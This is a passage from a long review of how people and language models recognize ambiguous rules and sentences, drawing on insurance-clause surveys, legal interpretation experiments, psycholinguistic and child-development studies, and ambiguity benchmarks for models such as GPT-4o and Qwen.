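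So readers recognize unclear cases a little better than chance, at least when many readers' estimates are averaged. A single reader's estimate would be noisier. On some stories where nearly everyone agreed, recruits slightly underestimated the agreement, as a reader would who had only a vague sense of other people's views and guessed somewhere in the middle each time.

The researchers' sorting of the stories was also imperfect, and not only for the few policies whose three versions drew similar answers. In the versions they considered clearly covered, 89 percent of recruits said yes, but in those they considered clearly not covered, only 72 percent said no. Waldon and colleagues suspect that clauses listing what a policy excludes, as in two policies on identity theft, are harder to follow. They also suggest that recruits may have favored policyholders, though no such effect appeared in the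 experiment in the park.

### Using one's own answer as evidence

Expecting others to agree with you isn't necessarily irrational, because your own answer is evidence about how people read the clause. Suppose you know nothing about how readers divide between yes and no, and consider every split from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. You then ask one reader, who says yes. By a standard result in probability, the chance that the next reader also says yes is

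(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3.

You can count yourself as the one reader you asked. In the table, people who took a side gave average estimates of 60.5 to 72.5 percent, close to two-thirds. This match makes the readers look less foolish, though it is only rough, since counting "can't decide" as a third possible answer lowers the two-thirds figure to one-half.

The choice of stories can also make readers seem to overestimate how many people agree with them. Suppose half of all claims split readers 50 to 50 and the other half split them 90 to 10. On an evenly split claim, every reader has 50 percent of people on her side. On a lopsided claim, nine readers in ten have 90 percent on their side and the tenth has 10 percent, for an average of 82. The average over all claims is 66. A reader who can't tell the two kinds apart and always guesses that 66 percent agree with her is therefore right on average.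 But a researcher who tests her only on evenly split claims will record an overestimate of 16 points, much like the one Waldon and colleagues found on their unclear stories.

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement reply that people keep the bias even after learning about it. According to Solan and colleagues, Krueger and Clement showed college students 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I am a very sociable person", and asked whether each student agreed and how many others would. Explaining false consensus bias to the students did not significantly reduce their estimates, so Krueger and Clement called the effect "truly false consensus". Their reply has force because a warning that estimates tend to be too high is itself evidence that someone reasoning well should take into account. But the test concerned personality traits, and a general warning doesn't tell anyone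 which of her estimates to lower or by how much. Projecting one's own view may well still be a sensible starting point that people then fail to correct.

Whether the reasoning is sound hardly matters for a system that refers cases, because a reader who always estimates that two-thirds of people agree with her gives estimates that can't separate hard cases from clear ones. To tell them apart, she needs information beyond her own answer, and the participants in Waldon and colleagues' study evidently had little of it.

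### Predicting which reading most people prefer

Projecting one's own view works much better for guessing which side the majority takes. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) studied 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text. In each, the judge relied on one canon, a rule of thumb for reading legal texts, over another that supported a different reading. Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers how they read the disputed words. In a given dispute, about three-quarters tended to favor the same reading, and the court had adopted that reading in about four out of five disputes.

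Lawyers who were paid for accuracy also predicted the majority's reading about four times in five. Someone who just assumed that most people shared her reading would have been right about three times in four. If deciding a case means finding the reading that most people would adopt, readers can do it fairly well by assuming that others agree with them, but that assumption doesn't help them recognize hard cases.

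Language models have improved at this kind of prediction. In 2023, Waldon and colleagues prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then a leading model but now outdated, to predict how many of 100 English speakers would consider each claim covered. Without examples, 98 percent of its predictions were "ninety" or "eighty", and they accounted for 19 percent of the variation in people's answers. Nine worked examples raised this to 33 percent. In one story, a lightning storm cuts off the power, and a man takes a candle up to his attic, drops it and burns most of his roof. Only 3 percent of people thought his "storm damage" cover applied, but even with the examples the model's most frequent prediction was "ninety".

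By 2025, Martínez found that flagship models predicted the consensus reading as reliably as judges did, but no better. This result is more encouraging than Purushothama and colleagues' result with mostly open models on the 138 insurance stories, but the tasks differed. Martínez tested whether models could predict which reading prevails, while Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with how people had divided. In the latter study, the models could answer only yes or no, although the human readers could also answer "can't decide".

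A model can therefore predict the majority's reading well and still overlook hard cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes there is one correct answer. Scoring the model against the majority's reading makes the same assumption. If 55 percent of readers prefer one reading, a model that chooses it gets full credit without mentioning the other 45 percent.

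### Doubting one's own reading and predicting disagreement

The experiments described so far asked people to predict agreement. In practice, someone who refers cases is more likely to ask whether the rule is ambiguous. Farnsworth and colleagues (2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students to test whether the two questions get the same answers.

One of their cases concerned a federal law that sets a minimum sentence of five years for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant had sprayed 50 milligrams of the drug onto blotter paper, and the drug and paper together weighed five grams. The students had to consider whether the paper counted toward the weight. When the researchers asked whether a statute was ambiguous, students with strong views about who should win were much less likely to say that it was. This bias disappeared when the researchers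 asked instead whether ordinary readers of English would agree about the statute's meaning.

The Litigation and Trial blog post *univ of chicago professors and judges debate ambiguity about ambiguity* (2010) quotes the researchers' explanation. They think that someone who considers whether a text is ambiguous, or whether two readings of it are plausible, relies on how sure she feels, and that her wishes affect this feeling. A question about ordinary readers directs her attention to other people. This finding weakens the argument that recognizing that a text is unclear, unlike deciding what it requires, takes no value judgment, because people's preferences can influence whether they see a text as clear even if they don't intend to make such a judgment.

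The post also quotes criticism from the law professor William Eskridge and Judge Frank Easterbrook. Eskridge objected that the survey invited respondents to apply their own values by repeatedly asking which reading was "better". Easterbrook noted that the students saw the clause in isolation, while the judges in the real case knew the rest of the statute. He was surprised that so many students had found the clause clear. He said that every appeals judge and Supreme Court Justice who heard the case considered the statute ambiguous, and that they disagreed only about what to do in response.

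If Easterbrook is right, judges found it much easier to agree that the law in this case was ambiguous than to agree on the outcome, which is what defenders of referral hope for. But opposing lawyers had already set out both readings for the judges. This is also a single case, which reached the Supreme Court because people had disputed it.

The researchers then turned from recognizing ambiguity to deciding what a statute means. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester. They report in detail on four cases from the Supreme Court:

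- whether a man who offers to trade his gun for cocaine "uses" the gun in a drug crime
- whether someone who sells a pornographic video must know that a performer is a minor to be guilty under a federal statute
- whether someone who lies on a form must know that the matter falls within a government agency's jurisdiction
- whether a "reasonable attorney's fee" includes the fees of experts who advised the attorney.

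Each student stated which side should win as a matter of policy and which side had the better reading of the statute. They were supposed to set their policy preference aside when judging the readings, but they couldn't. In the video case, 85 percent of those who strongly wanted the government to win thought its reading fit the ordinary meaning better, compared with 11 percent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. Other students said which reading ordinary readers would think fit better. Preference made almost no difference to their answers, with 37 percent of the government's strong supporters and 40 percent of the defendant's choosing the government's reading.

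In other cases the effect of policy preference only shrank. Across all four cases, moving one step along a four-point scale of policy preference shifted a student's reading by about 0.53 of a step when the question was about ordinary meaning, and by 0.21 when it was about ordinary readers. Asking what the drafters had intended reduced the shift only to 0.48. Students asked to predict a court's decision also tended to predict the one they wanted. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2013), the published follow-up, likewise concludes that asking about an ordinary reader helps to separate interpretation from preference. Preferences thus distort both judgments about whether a statute is ambiguous and decisions about what it means. Asking about ordinary readers reduces the distortion in both, and Farnsworth and colleagues found that it made a greater difference to decisions about meaning.

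Removing a bias doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and these surveys did not check the students' predictions against ordinary readers' answers. Both experiments on insurance policies suggest that the predictions could be far off. But the students can't simply have projected their own readings onto ordinary readers, because then their preferences would have affected their answers as strongly as before. The researchers speculate that law students imagine ordinary readers as a little less sharp than themselves. Most of the judges who read the sand story likewise expected less agreement from lay people than from other judges. People may project less when they think about readers unlike themselves. If so, an insurer should ask its adjusters how policyholders would read a clause, rather than how other adjusters would.

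### Decisions without an answer key

Poor recognition in these experiments doesn't prove that recognizing a hard case is harder than deciding it, because the insurance experiments never scored the decisions. Of the 60 lay readers of the sand story, 52 took a side, and all 52 decided correctly if any defensible answer counts. If the correct answer is the one most judges gave, 25 of the 60 decided correctly. If it is the more common answer among the lay readers, 27 did, but only because "yes" led "no" by two people. The success rate therefore ranges from 42 to 87 percent, depending on which answers count as correct, and none of these figures is comparable with an average overestimate of 19.4 points.

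The experiments also did not require readers to think of the second reading themselves, which may be the hardest step in practice. Solan and colleagues told their readers that the case depended on whether "pollution" had caused the damage and, in the exclusion version, that the insurer claimed it had. Farnsworth and colleagues stated both sides' readings. An adjuster who receives an ordinary claim has no such help, so she could do worse than these readers. But the insurance readers had to answer before they estimated how many people would agree with them, which may have made the other answer seem less popular. An adjuster who estimates how readers would divide before she makes up her own mind might do better.

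A fairer comparison would use one poll to score both tasks. Chief Justice John Roberts, whom Purushothama and colleagues quote, suggested settling questions of ordinary meaning by polling 100 ordinary speakers of English. A researcher could run such a poll for each of many disputes, then ask lawyers which reading got the most votes and whether the vote was close. Their answers would measure how well they decide what a rule requires and how well they recognize that it is unclear, at least for people who accept that a text means what most ordinary readers take it to mean.

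## Experiments on readers of ambiguous sentences and on children

The experiments on legal readers skipped the step of noticing that a word has a second possible meaning. Psychologists have studied this step with single sentences since the 1960s, partly to find out whether people settle on one meaning before they notice there is another.

### Readers who see one meaning

People overlook most ambiguity, usually without harm. In *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, the linguist Thomas Wasow mentions a computer program that found 455 ways to parse a 14-word request for sales figures from 1973 and 1972. A person sees one, because the rest make no sense in context, and overlooking such readings isn't an error.

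But people can also overlook a sense of a word that they know. Wasow gave his students a riddle about a boat full of people that passes under a bridge and comes out without "a single person" on board, though nobody got off. The answer is that everyone aboard was married. Only one of more than 100 students found it, even though they knew it was a riddle and the lecture was about language. Riddles survive because they fool people, so this one is weak evidence about ordinary sentences.

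Foss, Bever and Silver (1968), in *The comprehension and verification of ambiguous sentences*, asked 40 undergraduates whether a picture matched a sentence. When the sentence was ambiguous and the picture showed the meaning most people expect, the students answered as quickly as they did for unambiguous sentences. When the picture showed the other meaning, they could recover it, but this took longer. If they had been holding both meanings in mind, neither picture should have slowed them down.

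Judging whether an ambiguous sentence is true is similar to applying a rule to a claim, because both involve comparing words with facts and answering yes or no. In *Judging the veracity of ambiguous sentences*, 80 people looked at pictures, heard sentences and judged whether each sentence was true. An ambiguous sentence followed five clear ones with the same structure. People noticed the ambiguity most often when the sentence was true on both meanings, perhaps because the picture then illustrated both. In a hard case, the facts fit only one reading, so they offer less of a hint that there is another. People who said they had noticed the ambiguity before answering took longer to respond. Either checking a second meaning takes time, or slower people have more chance to notice one.

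### Readers who leave the meaning open

In the sentence "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated", either woman could have done the scratching. If the maid is replaced with a son, the pronoun shows who did it, since "himself" must refer to the son and "herself" to the princess. Traxler, Pickering and Clifton (1998), in *Adjunct attachment is not a form of lexical ambiguity resolution*, tracked readers' eye movements over sentences like these. People read the ambiguous version faster than either clear one. If readers normally noticed and weighed both meanings, the ambiguous version should have been slower.

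One explanation is a race between the two meanings, in which the reader adopts whichever she works out first. In the version of this idea that Logacev describes, the time needed to work out a meaning varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose each meaning takes 300 or 500 milliseconds, with equal chances. A clear sentence allows only one meaning, which takes 400 milliseconds on average. An ambiguous sentence allows both, and the faster one takes 500 milliseconds only if both are slow, so the average is

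(3/4 × 300) + (1/4 × 500) = 350 milliseconds.

On this account, the reader has chosen a meaning, and reads faster precisely because there were two to choose from.

Another explanation is that readers save time by not choosing. They understand that somebody scratched herself and leave open who it was. Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008) compared the two explanations in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*. "Underspecification" here means leaving a choice of meaning open, not missing facts. They gave 36 sentences of this kind, mixed with 106 others, to 144 students, who pressed a button to reveal each word. A third of the students always answered a question about the scratching, such as "Did the maid scratch in public?" Another third always got an easy question, such as "Was anyone humiliated?", and the rest got an easy question only occasionally.

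Students who expected questions about the scratching averaged 586 milliseconds on the pronoun, compared with 449 and 472 in the other two groups. Students who expected easy questions read the next few words faster after an ambiguous pronoun than after a clear one, as in the earlier study, although the advantage over the princess version was statistically weak. Those who expected questions about the scratching read these words no faster in the ambiguous version than in the princess version. A simple race model predicts the same advantage for ambiguous sentences whatever questions readers expect.

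Even the careful group seems to have put off choosing. They took longer to answer questions about ambiguous sentences than about clear ones, which suggests that they were still working out the meaning when they were asked. They chose the princess in about 58 percent of their answers, so they were far from agreeing. Swets and colleagues concede that a defender of the race account could reply that readers did choose a meaning at first, and then learned from the repeated questions to look for another. The experiment can't exclude this, because nobody asked the students whether they had noticed two meanings.

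On both explanations, a reader can finish an ambiguous sentence without recognizing that it is ambiguous. But if Swets and colleagues are right, she may not have decided what it means either. An adjuster may have read "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph" many times as being about wind damage, without ever choosing between direct and remote causes. When the wave claim arrives, she has no settled view to overcome, and the claim prompts her to choose, much as a question about the scratching would prompt a reader. An adjuster who has always taken "from" to mean direct damage does have a view to overcome, and the claim doesn't prompt her to choose.

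A person's reading speed does not reliably show whether a sentence is ambiguous. In 1966 the psychologist Donald MacKay found that people took longer to complete a sentence fragment if it contained an ambiguity, but in another task ambiguity speeds people up.

### What speakers notice before they speak

People who write rules could prevent some hard cases by noticing ambiguities first. Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), in *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?*, tested whether speakers notice and avoid ambiguities. Each speaker described one picture in a group so that a partner could identify it. Some groups contained a flying bat and a baseball bat, which share a name, and others contained a large and a small flying bat. According to Wasow, speakers added a distinguishing word such as "big" or "small" 99 percent of the time for the two animals, but only about 60 percent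 of the time for the animal and the baseball bat, and otherwise just said "bat".

This is probably because a speaker starts with an idea and then finds a word for it. Two flying bats fit the same idea, so she can see the problem before she chooses any words. A flying bat and a baseball bat are different ideas that only share a word. Speakers did notice this ambiguity once they had said the word. If they had just called one picture a "bat" and then had to describe the other, they consistently avoided using "bat" alone again.

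Someone drafting a policy for a man with two houses would therefore see at once that "the house" is ambiguous. She is less likely to notice that a word she has chosen for one meaning also has another. She also has a harder task than these speakers, who had both pictures in front of them.

Ferrell and Rohde's *Seeing the moose with binoculars* is the newest challenge to this view. They had 80 people listen to a short story with several ambiguous sentences, such as "Zainab saw a moose with binoculars", and look at a cartoon that showed which meaning was right. When these people retold the story to someone who hadn't seen the cartoon, they removed the ambiguity in 73.9 percent of 245 instances. The rate was 80.3 percent for pronouns, 78.8 percent for phrases like "with binoculars" and 61.7 percent for sentences like "Every hiker sees a moose", which could involve one moose or many. It was 70.6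 percent for ambiguous words, but this was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

Speakers may be better at anticipating ambiguity in whole sentences than the experiment with the bats suggests. But someone who has just seen a cartoon of a moose holding binoculars may well say that the moose had binoculars because that is what she saw, without noticing any ambiguity. To tell how often people rephrased a sentence because it was ambiguous, we would need to know how often they rephrase clear ones. The weak result for single words also fits the earlier finding.

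Liu, Sorace and Smith, in *Do bilinguals avoid ambiguity or minimise processing effort?*, repeated the naming task in Mandarin, where the same spoken word can mean glass noodles or a celebrity's fans. Mandarin speakers living in Britain used ambiguous names more often than speakers in China who relied mostly on Mandarin. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking for ambiguity and finding another name. The result suggests that speakers are more likely to leave an ambiguity unresolved when they have other demands on their attention, as a busy adjuster does.

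People who try to be clear may also respond to the wrong cue. For *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)* (2006), Victor Ferreira asked people to make sentences easier to understand by adding or omitting optional words. "The team defeated in the Super Bowl" can briefly mislead a reader into thinking that the team won, while "the team beaten" can't. Wasow reports that people added "that was" more often when the team was described as "winning", which makes the misreading more plausible, but equally often for "defeated" and "beaten". They reacted to a general sense that the sentence might mislead and did not check whether its wording allowed the misreading. A drafter who worked this way would clarify some sentences that were already clear.

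### Children who think an unclear message is clear

Young children make the same mistake more openly. In a typical experiment, a child sees pictures of a strawberry and a tomato, and the experimenter then hides one behind a card with a hole that shows only a patch of red. Beck, Robinson and Freeth (2007) explain in *Can children resist making interpretations when uncertain?* that children under about 7 consistently claim to know which picture it is. They persist even after learning that they were wrong earlier, and even when the experimenter rewards caution. In studies by Elizabeth Robinson and others, children of this age also said that a speaker whose message fitted two objects had "said enough", and they blamed the listener when communication failed.

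These children may prefer guessing to admitting ignorance. To test this, Beck and Robinson (2001), in *Children's ability to make tentative interpretations of ambiguous messages*, let children look for more information before choosing where a toy was hidden. Children of 7 and 8 were more likely to look after an ambiguous message than after a clear one, but children of 5 and 6 were not. The younger children could still treat their choice as tentative afterward, when they had reason to reconsider it. An adjuster with the same habits would be no more likely to refer the wave claim than a clear one, but would accept a correction on appeal.

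Beck and colleagues then made it even easier for children to hold off answering. They told 52 children that a second clue was coming, so a child with an ambiguous first clue only had to wait. The 5- and 6-year-olds did as badly as when the experimenter asked whether they really knew where the toy was, but the 7- and 8-year-olds found waiting easy. In a second experiment, the task imposed the delay, so the children didn't have to decide whether to answer or wait. This time, 5- and 6-year-olds did well, which suggests that part of their difficulty is deciding what to do about an unclear message.

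Children also react to ambiguity before they can report it. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which 5-year-olds took longer to start searching a dolls' house when a clue fitted two hiding places. In another study they cite, children of 5 and 6 paused and looked puzzled at ambiguous building instructions, though they tended to say that they understood. *The development of preschoolers' appreciation of communicative ambiguity* (2012) followed 34 children from age 4 to 5 and found that ambiguity affected where they looked. The lowest grade of recognition, sensing that a message is unclear, therefore seems to come years before a child can say so. This hesitation can lead to referral only if the child acts on it or someone else is watching for it.

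One of several explanations for the overconfidence, which Beck and colleagues call premature closure, is that children stop searching at the first object that fits the message, and finding it convinces them that the message was good. In another study, children aged 4 and 5 had to say whether they could tell which of four boxes of colored pieces a model came from. They did well when all the boxes were open. When only some were open, they made a related mistake and judged from those alone, as if the closed boxes could not contain a match. An adjuster makes the same mistake by calling the wave claim clear without reading the hail clause.

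### One picture and two reasonable people

Carpendale and Chandler (1996) offered a deeper explanation: young children don't yet understand that two people can reasonably interpret the same thing differently. Most children can pass a false-belief test by age 5. In the usual version, a doll puts a sweet in a basket and leaves, someone moves the sweet, and the child must say where the doll will look for it. The doll is wrong because she lacks a fact. Carpendale and Chandler instead used things like the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Two people can see this drawing differently even though they have the same information and neither is wrong.

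Carpendale's thesis at the University of British Columbia describes studies of 20 children aged 5 to 8, then 15 adults, then 48 more children. The 5-year-olds passed the false belief test easily, but usually only children of 7 or 8 understood that an ambiguous picture can legitimately be interpreted in more than one way. All the children accepted differences of taste, so the younger ones did not reject every kind of disagreement. *Children's understanding of the interpretive nature of the mind* (Lalonde, 1997) reports the same order of development in six other studies, which used pictures that were almost entirely covered.

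This order supports the claim that recognizing a hard case requires a model of other interpreters. An adjuster who recognizes that the wave claim is hard must accept that someone who has read the same policy and knows the same facts could reasonably disagree with her. Knowing that other people can be mistaken is not enough. A 5-year-old can explain a disagreement by saying that one side missed something, and Tom and his insurer are likely to explain theirs the same way. Deciding whom to believe doesn't require the later insight either. Amemiya (2024) notes that in earlier research children successfully used signs of trustworthiness to judge which of two conflicting people was more likely to be right.

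But the evidence is indirect, because many abilities improve between 5 and 7, and two that appear at about the same age need not depend on each other. As Beck and colleagues point out, Carpendale and Chandler's account also doesn't easily explain why younger children hesitate over ambiguous messages at all. The hidden strawberry differs from the duck-rabbit because lifting the card settles what is behind it. A child could recognize that she doesn't know what is there without thinking about anyone else's mind. In Dworkin's terms, she needs to recognize only uncertainty. The argument that children must think about other people's minds is stronger for the duck-rabbit, where no hidden fact makes one interpretation right.

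Adults have understood for years that people can reasonably disagree, but they still overlooked the second meaning of "single". This understanding may be necessary for recognizing hard cases, but a person also needs some reason to think about how others might read the rule at the right moment.

### When someone points out the ambiguity

Adults do much better at finding a second meaning once they know there is one. MacKay and Bever (1967) told people that sentences had two meanings and timed how long they took to find both. People were quickest when a single word was ambiguous, slower with phrases like "small men and women", where "small" may or may not apply to the women, and slowest with sentences where the difference in structure was less visible. Prideaux and Baker (1976) illustrate the last kind with a sentence about police who are to stop drinking, which could mean their own drinking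 or other people's. In a later experiment, reported in *The recognition of ambiguity*, Prideaux found no significant difference in errors between the two kinds of structural ambiguity, though both differed from ambiguous words.

Second meanings can also be obvious without a hint. Wasow notes that the road sign "Slow Children" amuses people because the silly reading is easy to see with so little context. This is good evidence that people usually have the knowledge to find a second meaning but lack a reason to look. An insurer could give adjusters a reason by asking them, for every claim, what else the decisive words might mean. Similar help, in the form of feedback and training, made even 5-year-olds better at the task with the boxes, and they were still better several months later.

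A standing instruction to look for a second meaning helps people less than being told, correctly, that one exists. MacKay and Bever's readers could stop when they found the second meaning, but adjusters would mostly be looking for one that doesn't exist. Forster and Bednall had people classify words as ambiguous or unambiguous, and concluded that people search all the meanings they have stored before answering that a word has only one. This is the asymmetry from complexity theory on a small scale. The instruction would also produce false alarms, because people who look hard enough will find readings as silly as the one of the road sign.

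### How a disputed rule differs from an ambiguous sentence

In most of these experiments, grammar or a dictionary clearly supports both meanings, so a reader who notices the second one knows the sentence is ambiguous. For example, "single" can plainly mean unmarried. But an adjuster who thinks of the remote reading of "from" still has to judge whether it is reasonable. The experiments therefore measure only whether people notice a second reading, which is the first step in recognizing a hard case. Pointing out that reading makes only this step easy.

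A speaker who says "bat" also has one of the two objects in mind, and the listener can ask which one she means. The person who wrote a policy may never have thought about waves, in which case asking would not help.

Participants in the experiments also have only seconds to respond and little reason to look for ambiguity, whereas lawyers in a lawsuit have months and are paid to find it. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how an adjuster handles a stack of routine claims than to how a court handles a dispute. If the insurer refuses Tom's wave claim and he hires a lawyer, the lawyer will point out the second reading, but if Tom accepts the refusal, perhaps nobody will ever notice it.

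## Tests of language models on ambiguous sentences

Researchers have tested language models on the same problem, and the models also often settle on one meaning. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test, AmbiEnt. It contains 1,645 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. "John and Anna are married" makes "John and Anna are not a couple" false if it means they are married to each other, but leaves it open if it means only that each of them is married. As with hard cases, a pair counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers.

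GPT-4, which was new at the time but is now long out of date, had to write out the different readings of the ambiguous pairs. Human judges accepted 32 percent of the readings it wrote, compared with about 90 percent of those in the dataset. When the researchers supplied the readings and asked true-or-false questions about them, GPT-4 was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Its answers also contradicted each other for 76 percent of pairs of readings, where it agreed that a sentence could mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and that it could *only* mean the second.

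These questions covered only ambiguous sentences, so they couldn't reveal false alarms. In a separate trial, the researchers used a smaller model to flag ambiguous political claims. It caught 89 percent of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but those made up only 12 percent of everything it flagged. Some of the rest were real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned.

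### Clear and ambiguous pronouns

A better test includes clear sentences that closely resemble the ambiguous ones. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used 962 clear and 968 ambiguous sentences that other researchers generated from templates. One clear sentence is "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", where "he" is almost certainly Matthew. An ambiguous one is "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", where either woman could be moving. Each sentence comes with a question, such as who wanted to ask a question. The study measures how often a model names the right person in the clear sentences and how often it detects the ambiguity in the others.

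People had already judged some of these sentences on a five-step scale, from "definitely" the first person, through "mostly ambiguous", to "definitely" the second. These people detected 78.5 percent of the ambiguities and got 76.8 percent of the clear sentences right.

Shore and colleagues tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using six prompts. The plain prompt contained only the sentence and the question. The other five raised the possibility of ambiguity in different ways. The table gives both scores and their average, in percent.

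| Prompt | GPT-4o: ambiguities detected | GPT-4o: clear sentences right | GPT-4o: average | Llama: ambiguities detected | Llama: clear sentences right | Llama: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 22.9 | 87.7 | 55.3 | 3.7 | 90.3 | 47.0 |
| Answer "ambiguous" if you find it so | 83.4 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 5.5 | 86.2 | 45.9 |
| Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 89.7 | 37.3 | 63.5 | 44.4 | 61.5 | 52.9 |
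| Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved? | 99.6 | 5.2 | 52.4 | 24.9 | 63.8 | 44.3 |
| Do you have any doubt? | 79.9 | 35.5 | 57.7 | 3.5 | 85.4 | 44.5 |
| Think step by step | 93.3 | 17.1 | 55.2 | 75.2 | 42.9 | 59.0 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o handled clear sentences well but missed most of the ambiguities. The prompt that began with "wait" presupposed an ambiguity, and GPT-4o then found one in almost every sentence. Inviting the models to answer "ambiguous" raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 83 percent but left Llama's below 6 percent.

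A smaller test of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that reasons before it answers, gave similar results. With one prompt, o3 detected 73.2 percent of the ambiguities and got 41.6 percent of the clear sentences right. With another, it detected 84.5 percent of the ambiguities and got 36.0 percent of the clear sentences right. Shore and colleagues conclude that models can do either task well but not both at the same time.

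### Correcting for willingness to flag

Like a system that flags every insurance claim, a program that always prints "ambiguous" misses nothing, so a high detection rate shows little by itself. Averaging the two scores is a simple way to correct for this. Suppose a program ignores the sentence, flags a random share f of all sentences, and somehow names the right person in every clear sentence that it doesn't flag. It detects a share f of the ambiguities and gets 1 − f of the clear sentences right, so its average is

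(f + (1 − f)) / 2 = 1/2,

whatever f is. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, uses a similar average, called balanced accuracy, for the same reason.

People average 77.6 percent. GPT-4o averages 55.3 percent with the plain prompt, 62.7 when invited to answer "ambiguous" and 52.4 with the "wait" prompt. Between the plain prompt and the "wait" prompt, its detection rate rose by 77 points while its average fell slightly. So the prompts mostly changed how readily GPT-4o flagged a sentence, much as a designer does by moving the threshold for referral, and did far less to help it tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The trade-off that Shore and colleagues describe would be expected from anyone who distinguishes them imperfectly.

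The averages understate how well the models distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones, because naming the wrong person in a clear sentence lowers the score even though the model hasn't called the sentence ambiguous. For the same reason, Llama can score below 50 without being worse than random at spotting ambiguity.

People's advantage over the models depends partly on how their answers are scored. The study counts "probably Matthew" as right for a clear sentence and as a detection of ambiguity for an ambiguous one, so someone who always answered "probably" could do well on both. If only "definitely" counts as right for clear sentences, people's score on them falls to 50.9 percent and their average to 64.7, close to GPT-4o's best average of 63.5. This scoring is harsh, since "probably Matthew" is a sensible answer when a sentence merely favors Matthew. But people did react more to ambiguity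 than GPT-4o. Their answers shifted markedly toward "mostly ambiguous" for the ambiguous sentences, while GPT-4o, given the same five options, chose it only slightly more often.

Even GPT-4o's best average performance would be of little use for deciding which claims to refer to a reviewer. Suppose a system performed as GPT-4o did when told to stop and consider the context. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them hard, it would flag about 45 of the hard claims, but also as many as 596 of the 950 clear ones. In the worst case, only 7 percent of the claims sent to the reviewer would be hard, compared with 5 percent of all claims.

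These scores show that a model can decide clear cases well and still overlook most of the unclear ones. But only the clear sentences have a right answer, so the scores don't establish whether recognizing a hard case is easier than deciding it.

Shore and colleagues also tried two of their prompts on 62 ambiguous items from AmbiEnt and 62 clear counterparts. The models got 68 to 74 percent of the clear items right but detected only 0 to 21 percent of the ambiguities. When invited to answer "ambiguous", GPT-4o flagged none of these items, though the same invitation had led it to flag 83 percent of the ambiguous pronouns. A prompt that makes a model cautious about one kind of text may therefore have no effect on another. One possible reason is that the task already offers a noncommittal answer (that the first sentence leaves the second open), which a model in doubt may choose instead.

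### Chinese sentences

Two studies of Chinese found similar weaknesses in openly available models. In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 900 ambiguous sentences and at least two unambiguous rewrites of each. They asked eight models whether sentences were ambiguous. The best, DeepSeek-R1, was right 65.6 percent of the time, and the reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous. If the test included all the rewrites, a program that always answered "not ambiguous" would have been right about as often as DeepSeek-R1.

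A much smaller language model that the researchers trained on labeled examples was right 94.7 percent of the time. The researchers also gave this model the length of each sentence, which may have helped it for reasons unrelated to meaning, since people often clarify a sentence by adding words. But DeepSeek-R1 also improved, without further training, when its prompt included similar labeled examples. Its score on a measure that weighs ambiguous and unambiguous sentences equally rose from 62.6 to 87.0 out of 100. This suggests that part of its trouble was not knowing how much room for misreading a sentence must have before people call it ambiguous.

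Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, built a set of 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 clear sentences. They tested Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, all released before 2026. The models judged between 43 and 63 percent of the sentences correctly when limited to one-word answers, and many, especially the Gemma models, were strongly biased toward answering "yes".

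In a second task, Mo and colleagues showed the models an ambiguous sentence and a similar clear one and asked which was more ambiguous. The models had to pick one, so their willingness to call a sentence ambiguous couldn't affect the result. Each pair appeared in both orders, so always picking the first sentence would score 50 percent. The models scored between 51 and 56 percent, so they had difficulty telling the sentences apart, at least when they answered immediately. Reasoning step by step helped in most cases, though the task remained difficult.

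The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, shows that it sometimes failed to find a second meaning and sometimes found both meanings but wrongly dismissed one. It interpreted one phrase as "the gardener who tends the garden" and concluded that no other reading existed, although the same words can be an instruction to take care of the garden's gardener. For another phrase, it identified both "all the damaged machinery" and "the completely damaged machinery" as possible readings, but classified the phrase as unambiguous because the first reading was more natural.

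Mo and colleagues call this second mistake premature resolution. Whether it is a mistake depends on the standard for clarity, since courts can also call a text clear while finding the losing interpretation plausible. An insurer that wanted to see every claim with two plausible readings would have to tell the model not to choose between the readings. A model that had already listed both could then flag the claim without further analysis.

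### Whether models know more than they report

A model's internal states might reflect an ambiguity that its answers don't mention. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open models' answers about ambiguity with what a simple classifier could detect from their internal states. One test sentence was "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. The sentence stays ambiguous if "telescope" is replaced with "binoculars", but not if it is replaced with "book", because the man can't use a book to see her.

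When asked directly, the models judged 36 to 53 percent of these sentences correctly, and the highest-scoring model answered "yes" almost every time. The classifiers, called linear probes, give a fixed weight to each number a model computes as it processes a sentence. They were correct at least 90 percent of the time.

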